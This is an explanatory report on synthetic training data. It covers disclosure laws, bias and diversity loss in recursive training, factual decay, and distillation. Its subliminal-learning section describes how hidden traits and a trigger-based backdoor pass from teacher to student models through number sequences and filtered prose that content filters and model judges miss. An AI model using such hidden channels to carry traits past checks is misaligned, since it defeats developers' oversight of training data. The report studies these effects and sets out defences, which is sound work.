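These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. Compliance was poor at first. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers or open projects and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Three of the four summaries scored 100 per cent for transparency about synthetic and other data. Hugging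 Face's scored 60 per cent, partly because it left out the field for models on the market that generate synthetic data and put the information elsewhere. The Phi-4 document scored 9 per cent, although synthetic data made up about 40 per cent of that model's training mix. Microsoft released Phi-4 before the rules applied, so it has until August 2027 to publish a full summary.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published summaries since the January search. Naming the models that generated the data is useful even without percentages. For instance, anyone who reads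 that GPT-6 Astra was trained on output from GPT-5.6 knows not to treat GPT-5.6 as an independent judge of Astra.

California's AB 2013 requires less detail about synthetic data. Developers must post documentation of their training data before they offer a new or substantially modified generative system to Californians (California Civil Code, section 3111). The law also covers systems released since 2022, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the documentation must state whether the system uses synthetic data generation in its development, which a developer can answer with a yes or no.

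OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met California's deadline for disclosing information about their training data in varying detail, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, while xAI sued the state's attorney general. The law sets no specific penalty. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and lacking details of particular datasets.

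## Whether some groups of people lose more than others

Even if developers disclosed how much of their training data came from models, outsiders would not know whose writing was missing from it. Most degradation experiments report averages, and an average can stay the same while a model gets worse for people who supply little of the text. This could happen because random sampling affects small groups more, because quality filters may reject their language more often, or because generators can repeat stereotypes that later models learn.

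### Small samples and unequal filters

When models train on limited samples of earlier output, rare items tend to vanish first, and the same arithmetic applies to text by small groups of people. If a group writes 10 per cent of all text, the number of its documents in a random sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 9.5 per cent of the average. For a group that writes 1 per cent, the figure is 31 per cent. Sampling alone doesn't favour large groups on average, but a small group is more likely to be missing from the sample altogether.

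A filter can push in the same direction every time. Suppose a group writes 10 per cent of the text, and its pages pass a quality filter 40 per cent of the time, while everyone else's pass 60 per cent of the time. After filtering, the group's share is

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 6.9%

If the next model produces text in the same proportions as its training data, and the developer runs the same filter on its output, the ratio of the group's text to everyone else's falls by another third. The group's share of the text is 3.2 per cent after three rounds and 0.2 per cent after ten. Running three such filters in a row within a single pipeline would also reduce the share to 3.2 per cent, even if people had written every page.

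New human text limits this loss but does not prevent it. If half of the text entering each round is new human text in which the group has its original 10 per cent share, the group's share after filtering settles at about 5.2 per cent.

The ratio between the pass rates matters more than the difference, so a strict filter can do more harm than it seems to. FineWeb-Edu's threshold keeps only about 8 per cent of pages. If 5 per cent of the group's pages pass and 8 per cent of everyone else's do, the group's share falls to 6.5 per cent, a larger drop than in the example with a 20-point difference.

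These pass rates are invented. To find real ones, a developer would have to run the filter on text whose authors or dialects are known. If the rates differed, the developer could write separate rules for each dialect, as Reflection did for each subject.

### Filters and the variety of language

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, tested how repeated training and filtering affect the variety of generated English. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, over six rounds to write news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories. Each round started from the original model and used only the previous round's output. Variety fell most for stories. In this table, higher numbers mean more variety:

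| Stories written by | Unique three-word sequences | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.6% | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| First model | 44.2% | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Sixth model | 38.6% | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Most of the loss of variety in wording occurred in the first model, which trained only on human stories. The sampling settings, which favoured likely words, probably contributed. Sentence structure lost most of its variety in the later rounds, while variety of meaning hardly changed. A developer who checked only whether the stories covered different subjects would have missed the decline.

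Guo, Shang and colleagues then made the loop for stories more realistic in two ways. Mixing in fresh human stories, about a fifth of each round's data, helped only slightly. Discarding the 20 per cent of generated stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English made the decline much worse. The researchers explain that quality filters typically favour common, less inventive text.

The experiments did not compare groups of writers, so the result is only indirect evidence about dialects. Still, a classifier that favors standard grammar could easily reject text in a dialect with different rules. The effect depends on what the filter selects for, since the task-based filter in the experiments by Guo, Wu and Yiu reduced the damage instead.

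### When bias amplification stays within limits

A group can also keep its share of the data while the data about it becomes less accurate. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs that don't reveal whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of such photographs in the training data are labeled "nurse", a model that always chooses the most likely label will label all the women nurses. When people post these labels online, the next model learns from them. A model that chose labels at random in the proportions it had learned would keep the share labeled "nurse" at two thirds, although it would still mislabel many of the women.

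The researchers prove that the bias stays within a limit if people keep adding labels of their own. Suppose each round adds m labels from people and k from the current model, and a model's bias never exceeds that of its training data by more than δ. In the long run, the model's labels make up k/(m + k) of the data, so the data inherits that fraction of the total amplification A. In the worst case,

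A = A · k/(m + k) + δ, which gives A = δ · (m + k)/m

The limit is 2δ if people supply half of the new labels and 5δ if they supply a fifth. If they supply none, the formula gives no limit.

δ was small in an experiment with small images, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds in which models supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, the share of images labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset was growing.

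The result was much worse for imSitu, a set of photographs of activities such as cooking. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which 60 to 80 per cent of the labels were female, with an average of about 70 per cent. The first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97 per cent when models supplied most of the new labels and 95 per cent when people supplied half. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male. The theorem gave no useful limit here, because with a δ of 20 points it allowed every prediction to be female. Ordinary training on human labels, before the loop began, caused 20 of the 27 points of distortion.

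The results for text depended heavily on how the model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences over 13 rounds, with the model supplying 80 per cent of the new data. When it sampled randomly from the likelier words, 14.5 per cent of the completions were toxic at both the start and the end. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetition in this experiment, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, the toxic share fell to 11.5 per cent, but the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ, on which the limit depends, from the first model alone, which can make the limit too low.

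Training the model five times as long reduced the final number of quotation marks under beam search to 0.8. But it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary language, raising perplexity on unseen text from 32 to 599.

### A gender gap in generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on text it had generated. In the first round, they trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies divided evenly among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies in one of two ways. In the seeded version, it received the first 30 tokens of each human biography and wrote the rest, so people had still written nearly half of the text. In the few-shot version, it saw three human examples and wrote a complete biography.

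The researchers also compared two training methods. In the recursive method, they kept training one model on its latest output. In the other, they began each round from the same starting model, so errors could carry over only through the data.

To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's profession and a related one, such as attorney and paralegal. For each profession, g is the accuracy on men's biographies minus the accuracy on women's, in percentage points. The overall gap is

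gap = √( (g₁² + g₂² + … + g₂₈²) / 28 )

The table shows this gap after the first round on human text and after each further round.

| Further rounds | Human text only | Seeded, recursive | Few-shot, recursive | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
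| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

The human-only control is the best evidence that generated text caused the increase. With repeated training on the same human biographies, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13, but it rose above 18 at some point in every synthetic version. The gap also grew without the recursive method, so the data alone could carry the bias from one round to the next.

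### Whether fairness worsens first

Proskurina and colleagues also claim that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear, which would make the gap an early warning. Their evidence is that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded recursive version while the gap grew. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement doesn't show that collapse hadn't begun. A model's own text becomes easier for it to predict, so this figure can improve while the model gets worse at predicting human writing.

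MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is more informative. In the first synthetic round, the gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four versions, while the MMLU score fell by at most 1.6 points, which supports the claim. The order is less clear in later rounds. In the seeded recursive version, the gap hardly changed between the first and third rounds, while MMLU fell from 41.97 to 35.54. The gap then jumped to 20.37. Over all five rounds, MMLU fell from 42.14 to 32.08, so general ability also declined substantially.

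The control's MMLU score also fell. After four further rounds of training on human text it was 34.57, almost as low as the 33.82 in the seeded recursive version. Most of the decline therefore probably came from training repeatedly on a narrow set of biographies. This makes MMLU a poor sign of model collapse in this experiment, so the comparison can't establish that fairness fails before collapse begins.

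In the few-shot recursive results, the gap rose to 18.82 and then returned to about its starting level. Meanwhile, the MMLU score fell to 24.63, about the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.05 to 71.66. A model that guesses treats men and women equally, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model was getting worse for everyone. A developer therefore needs to check the accuracy for each group as well as the difference between groups.

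The results from the restarted few-shot version support the concern about hidden unfairness more clearly. By the fourth round, the gap reached 19.66 even though overall accuracy on professions improved to 83.36. A developer who saw only the overall accuracy would have considered this model better than the one trained on human biographies.

Large changes in a few professions drive the overall gap. In the fourth round of the seeded recursive version, attorneys, physicians and interior designers accounted for more than half of the sum of squares. One round later, the gap for physicians shrank from 44 to 12 points and the gap for interior designers from 49 to 21, while the gap for nurses grew from 25 to 43. The gap for attorneys grew more steadily, from 20.5 to 49 points in favour of men, as the model increasingly classified female attorneys as paralegals. Proskurina and colleagues report no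 repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much of the variation between rounds is chance.

Two other tests of bias gave mixed results in the seeded recursive version. On SoFA, which compares the likelihood a model assigns to stereotypes about different genders, the bias score rose from 0.509 to 1.020. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers stereotypical sentences to similar alternatives, the rate rose from 57.8 to 61.3 per cent in the first round but ended at 55.6. The researchers don't report either test for the human-only control, so repeated training may also have contributed to the SoFA increase.

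### Tests that hide the damage

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found that developers can miss growing unfairness if earlier models supply the test answers as well as the training labels. They trained image classifiers in series, each on labels from the one before. On two sets of handwritten or photographed digits, coloured to create artificial groups, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent over 40 generations, and the groups' error rates moved further apart. But when they tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost perfectly accurate, with no difference between the groups' error rates.

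In another set-up, image generators also learned from their predecessors. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the gender group that the researchers treated as the minority disappeared completely from the generated images. But one series of digit generators drifted towards a shape like an 8, which favoured one class of digits without much effect on the balance between groups. The outcome depended on which images the generators happened to drift towards, so a group's original size is not enough to predict how much it will lose. The CelebA models performed poorly from the start, so that experiment is a weak guide to how quickly any loss would occur in better models.

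Adding an equal amount of real data slowed the damage considerably. But Wyllie and colleagues point out that people who get poor results from a model may stop using it and contribute less to the next dataset, so that the new human data comes from a less varied population. The limit that Taori and Hashimoto prove does not cover this case, because they assume that new human labels always come from the original distribution.

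### Using generated data to fill gaps

Synthetic data can also help groups that existing data serves poorly. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) expanded their collection of Portuguese text and created a synthetic dataset to fill gaps in it. They also built post-training datasets for skills such as programming, using tools and answering questions from retrieved documents. Their open Portuguese language models, with 0.5 to 3.7 billion parameters, achieved leading scores on several Portuguese benchmarks.

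The Portuguese models from Corrêa and colleagues are evidence that a pipeline with synthetic data can produce good models for a language with fewer resources than English. They are weaker evidence for the synthetic text itself, because their scores reflect the whole pipeline, including the larger collection of human text and the continued training of existing models. To isolate the effect of the synthetic text, developers need to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without it. They would also need to test regional varieties, since a model could do well on standard benchmarks and still handle some forms of Portuguese poorly. The project also used models to grade human text for educational quality and toxicity, so it relied on models both to add text and to select it.

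Developers can also use generated data to correct an imbalance. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (Tiwald and Ebert, 2021) describes a generator that produces a new version of a census dataset while controlling for gender and racial bias. Tiwald and Ebert, who both worked at MOSTLY AI, which develops synthetic data, checked the result by comparing predictions from models trained on the original and generated records. This approach suits tables in which gender and race have their own columns. Web pages rarely include this information about the writer, so a developer would usually have to infer it, perhaps with another model that makes its own mistakes.

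*Beyond Privacy* (2023) argues that publishers of synthetic data can guarantee that any model trained on it meets a chosen standard of fairness. But these standards can conflict. Wyllie and colleagues rebalanced each training batch to contain equal numbers from every combination of group and label. On one dataset of digits, this brought the groups' rates of favourable predictions closer together, but their error rates moved further apart after the fifteenth generation, partly because error rates depend on the original labels, which may be biased.

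Rebalancing also needs enough examples to choose from. Wyllie and colleagues usually filled each batch from a pool 25 per cent larger than the batch. Suppose a batch of 100 images should contain 25 from each of four categories, but one category makes up 4 per cent of the pool of 125. The pool contains five images from that category, and its other 20 places in the batch go to randomly chosen images, most of which will come from larger categories.

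Rebalancing the data for the classifiers reduced unfairness on both sets of digits and on CelebA, but not on FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. The generator had already lost much of that balance, producing too few usable images of people from six of the seven racial groups.

Developers who rebalance text face a similar problem. In the filtering example, counting each of the group's surviving pages one and a half times would restore its share to 10 per cent. But those pages best matched the filter's criteria, and repeating them doesn't recover what the filter removed. A generator trained on the surviving pages could produce more text in the same style, but would have little basis for reproducing the rest of the group's writing. Developers can avoid this problem by changing the filter before it removes the pages.

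### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

A developer who could forecast which rare cases a model was at risk of losing might change the data in time to keep them. Running the full training loop many times under different conditions would usually take too much compute. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* proposes a method that needs less compute and relies mainly on single rounds of training.

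The researchers train many models on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, then record what each model generates. They use these results to estimate how likely each number is to lead to any other number in the next round. For six rounds, the estimated risk is

R = μ · P₀ · P₁ · P₂ · P₃ · P₄ · P₅ · h

Here μ gives the probability of each possible starting number, each P gives the probabilities of moving from one number to another, and h gives the probability of failure for each final number. Failure means that the last model produces typical rare examples at less than half the original rate.

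In one test, 20 per cent of the images showed bags and the rest showed T-shirts. Every training set contained 128 images, and in the case below, each round used 72 new real images. The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full loops. They also tried adding random changes to the generated images before the next round.

| Generated images | Observed failures | Forecast | Forecast if models simply copied proportions |
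|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Randomly changed | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |

After six rounds with the random changes, a classifier still identified more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. This happened even though more than half of every training set was real data.

The forecasts also worked reasonably well for nine of ten types of generator tested on simple two-dimensional data, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of an image-generation method called DDIM. Its behaviour kept changing from round to round, so single rounds of training gave a poor estimate of what would happen later.

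The method has not been tested on language or groups of people, and it required thousands of training runs even with only 128 images in each. Applying it to dialects would also require a definition of a typical example. If that definition came from a classifier trained mostly on standard English, the forecast could miss the features that speakers of the dialect consider most important.

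## Whether factual errors and hidden traits pass from model to model

Besides leaving things out, generated data can teach a student model things its developer never wanted. If a teacher model gives the wrong year for a treaty, the student may learn that year, though a historian checking the data can spot the error. The student may also learn to state dates confidently whether or not it knows them. And it may pick up a preference of the teacher's that appears nowhere in the text, which reviewers may not be able to find by reading.

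### Losing facts while staying fluent

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model loses factual accuracy before it loses fluency. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 8,000 short passages based on Wikipedia, of which the model from the previous round had written 25, 50 or 100 per cent. In each round, they asked the model factual questions from five MMLU subjects, including world religions and US history.

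They describe three stages. At first, the model answers reliably. Then it still answers in the requested format but makes more mistakes, often with high confidence. Finally, it stops following instructions and produces gibberish. When asked about Spanish motives in the Americas, the original model gave the right answer, expanding Spain's territories, a probability of 0.999. By the sixth round with 25 per cent generated text, the model chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936.

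The order of the stages is plausible, but the study by Keisha and colleagues is weak evidence for what causes it. The study has no series trained only on human text, and such training lowered MMLU scores by itself in the biographies experiment by Proskurina and colleagues. Some of the study's figures also conflict. It reports an average accuracy of 72 per cent for one prompt format, but the scale on its chart of the same experiment ends at 35 per cent.

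In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) found almost no loss of accuracy in a different loop. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters went through five rounds of answering 3,000 factual questions and training on its own answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions fell from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. The researchers had first rescaled the model's probabilities to match how often it was right, but after five rounds its average confidence was 4.9 points higher than its accuracy. Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

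Training on a model's own answers need not make it overconfident. If the model draws each answer y exactly in proportion to its probability p(y), the average push on its parameters is

Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The loop departed from this ideal in two ways. It trained on every answer twice, which pulled the model towards the particular answers it had happened to draw, and it used top-p sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens. When Sumit and colleagues removed both, the uncertainty in the model's answers stayed level, though they ran this version only once.

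A developer can correct most of the overconfidence without labelled data by rescaling the probabilities until the model's average uncertainty matches that of the calibrated starting model. But rescaling doesn't generally change which answers the model is most confident in, so the extra mistakes among those answers remain.

Neither experiment traces a particular false statement from one model's text into the next model's answers. Training a model on its own answers also exposes it to few errors it wasn't already making, while training it on a different model's answers can expose it to many.

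### Copying a confident manner

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers, as Alpaca had been trained on answers from an earlier OpenAI model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tried this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on Natural Questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

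The student models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time before training and 81 per cent afterwards. According to GPT-4, the share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent, the same as for ChatGPT. In one example, when asked how one machine learning method improves on another, the imitation model produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout.

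GPT-4's ratings of the answers followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so a model judge would not have caught the problem. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may even encourage false answers. If the teacher answers a question that the student can't, the student learns to guess by producing something that looks like an answer.

The same LLaMA model did much better, scoring 27, after training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. General conversations contained too few of the relevant facts for the model to learn them.

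### What checked reasoning changed

Later student models learned from long worked solutions, often filtered for correct answers, and gained real ability. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives figures for DeepSeek's finding that smaller models gain more from distillation than from reinforcement learning alone. The model distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, compared with 58.45 for its counterpart. The gap was much smaller with Mistral's models, at 60.71 compared with 58.91.

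Such gains could come from choosing familiar solutions more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) therefore measured how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A 7-billion-parameter student of R1 consistently solved more than its base model, which suggests the teacher's traces taught it new methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that distilled models can handle some new types of problem, which copying the surface of the traces would not easily explain.

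In one chemistry study, a student model picked up both ability and style from its teacher. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, Kimi K3, explained 40,000 reactions from patents. Training on these explanations raised the student's accuracy from 1.2 to 31.0 per cent. Two rounds of training on its own answers, checked against the recorded products, then raised it to 42.8 per cent.

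The teacher, Kimi K3, scored only 57.4 per cent when it predicted the products itself, and a stronger 27-billion-parameter student overtook it through distillation alone. This was possible because Kimi K3 was given the product recorded in the patent when it wrote each explanation. The students therefore learned from the patents as well as from the teacher, and a correct record limited how many of the teacher's errors they could inherit.

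The smaller student also took on the teacher's style. Before training, it reconsidered its reasoning in every trace, using phrases such as "wait". The teacher did so in 11 per cent of its traces, and the student in 13 per cent after training on them. Asking the student to think longer didn't improve its accuracy. Training made the student more accurate, but also easier to talk out of a correct answer. When Aneesh and colleagues told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, its accuracy fell by 3.7 points after distillation and by 9.2 points after the final stage.

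### Traits carried by number sequences

In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A developer instructs a teacher model to love cats.
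2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The developer fine-tunes a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
5. The developer asks the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat when asked about animals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in an open Qwen model. It can also appear when nobody asks about animals, such as when the student writes a short story.

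Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random parameters, and their theoretical explanation depends on a shared starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is still most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

Let θ₀ be the shared parameters and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is the small change that produced its preference. On a prompt about numbers, this change shifts the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Its component in the teacher's direction is proportional to

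Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the change that gave the teacher its preference, whatever the prompts are about. The argument applies to small changes and doesn't establish how strong the transfer will be.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its preference for cats depends on a, and the numbers it generates depend on a + 2b. Raising a by 1 gives the teacher its preference and shifts its numbers by 1. If a student starts from the same model, gradient descent matches the new numbers by raising a by 0.2 and b by 0.4, so the student acquires a fifth of the teacher's preference. In a different model, the numbers might depend on 2b − a. The same training would then lower a by 0.2 and reduce the student's preference for cats.

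### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, so a low rank r limits how the model can change. The value of α sets the size of the correction. In their tests, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. A student fine-tuned with a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9 per cent under Qwen's usual one.

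Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the pattern across ranks to Nief and colleagues' use of a single learning rate, although low ranks need larger ones. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3 per cent. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset had much less effect than adding new sequences.

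One possible explanation is that a student with plenty of capacity and little data can memorise the sequences, while a student with less capacity or more data can fit them more simply by adopting the tendency behind the numbers. The researchers picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, so the percentages show how strong the effect can get rather than its usual strength.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a hidden trait can pass from teacher to student even when the two don't share a starting point. They used small models from the open Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that assigned the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

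| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

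Traits did pass between different models, but usually weakly, and the strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. A shared starting point no longer helped in another set-up, where the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. In this form of distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers increasingly use such methods in post-training.

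In most of these studies, the researchers deliberately gave the teachers strong preferences for particular animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the results to some learned abilities and to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The backdoor involved names and French, and passed through number sequences that contained neither. The students were always weaker than their teachers, and one of the abilities transferred significantly only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

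### What content filters can miss

A list of numbers contains nothing for a text filter to remove. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a list. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived, which means that much of the signal lay in frequencies no reader would notice. In the OLMo models, only 5 to 36 per cent survived. Other researchers have traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the rare points in a sequence where teachers with different traits would produce different next tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), ignoring these tokens in training removes most of the effect.

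Ordinary prose can carry traits past a filter too. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher model with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, responds to everyday requests. Rules and a model judge, which is told which preference to look for, remove answers that refer to the country. A student trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, even when it is a different model from the teacher. Later work found faint traces of the preference that people and model judges could often identify, so a better filter might catch some cases.

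A bias can also pass through selection alone. In *logit-linear selection*, a developer starts with existing pairs of a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, and scores each pair by how much an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", moves a model towards A:

w = [log π(A | s) − log π(B | s)] − [log π(A) − log π(B)]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer. If A is twice as likely as B without the instruction and three times as likely with it, w is log(3/2), or about 0.41. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can come to favour owls, although the model wrote none of the answers. These experiments selected pairs deliberately and often strictly, in one case keeping only the top 5 per cent of those with a positive score. An ordinary judge's preferences would probably have a weaker effect, but filtering the answers by their wording would not remove it.

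Developers therefore need to test the student as well as the data. They can train a control student on text from an unmodified teacher and compare the two students. Feng, Springer and colleagues recommend testing with everyday requests as well as direct questions, because many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned cats or owls in other responses. Developers also need to train the test student with the method they plan to use, since the same data can have little effect with one method and a strong effect with another.

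Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait may miss related ones. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to look for traits without the training data, by comparing the LoRA correction with directions that represent words in the base model.

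Provenance records also help developers identify where the risk is highest, by showing which model wrote a dataset and what that model started from. A pipeline that trains a model on its own filtered answers always meets the condition of a shared starting point.

### Grounding text in clinical guidelines

False statements are easier to prevent, because a developer can give the generator a reliable source. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) did this with 178 official guidelines from Brazil's public health system. Four generators (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B) turned 5.4 million tokens of guidelines into about 70 million tokens of paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions with answers. The researchers continued pre-training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on this text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to judge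 clinical statements.

The tests used true-or-false statements written by GPT-5.2 and open questions. The test items below came from half of the guidelines. The model had seen paraphrases of these guidelines and articles based on them, but no generated questions and answers, so the tests measure recall of documents it had studied in another form.

| Model | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
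| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| Trained on text it generated itself | 60.2% | 50.1% |
| Trained on text from GPT-4.1-mini | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| Trained on text from all four generators | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| Four generators, then reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extra training | 79.3% | 80.0% |

Text generated by the target model itself gave the weakest results. Abonizio and colleagues attribute this to its shorter documents, which averaged 1,594 tokens, compared with 3,471 to 4,551 for the other generators, and probably left out doses and monitoring intervals. The model's score on open questions still rose by 22 points because the facts came from the guidelines.

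The researchers credit the diversity of the four generators for much of the gain on open questions. But four generators also produced four times as many documents, and no test had a single generator produce that many, so the volume of text may explain part of the gain. Diversity should still reduce the effect of a mistake that one generator makes consistently. If one generator always misstates a dose and the other three copy it correctly, only about a quarter of the passages giving that dose are wrong. The pipeline as described has no step for checking the generated documents against the guidelines.

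GPT-4.1 graded the open questions by comparing each answer with a reference answer based on the guideline. This is easier than judging medicine from memory, but GPT-4.1 is closely related to GPT-4.1-mini, one of the generators, which could bias its grading. The scores show no obvious bias of this kind, because text from GPT-5-nano alone scored slightly higher than text from GPT-4.1-mini (67.4 against 66.3 per cent). Abonizio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the model with health professionals, so the figures measure agreement with the guidelines as models interpret them.

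As a side effect of training on text from the four generators, average accuracy on five other tests fell from 68.8 to 64.1 per cent. The model also called more statements true. Its share of "true" answers rose from 49.9 to 58.9 per cent after continued pre-training, although only half of the test statements were true, perhaps because the generated text consisted mostly of affirmative statements. Reinforcement learning lowered the share to 53.0 per cent.

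A model can answer more accurately when given a source than when trained on text derived from that source. The original Qwen model, given guideline passages retrieved by similarity of meaning, scored 87.9 per cent on the true-or-false statements and 86.7 per cent on the open questions, more than the best specially trained model scored without them. Training could also interfere with the use of sources. The model trained on all four generators' text scored 71.1 per cent on the true-or-false statements both with and without the retrieved passages, which suggests that it relied on what it had learned in training even when given the guideline. After reinforcement learning, the same passages raised its score to 94.0 per cent.
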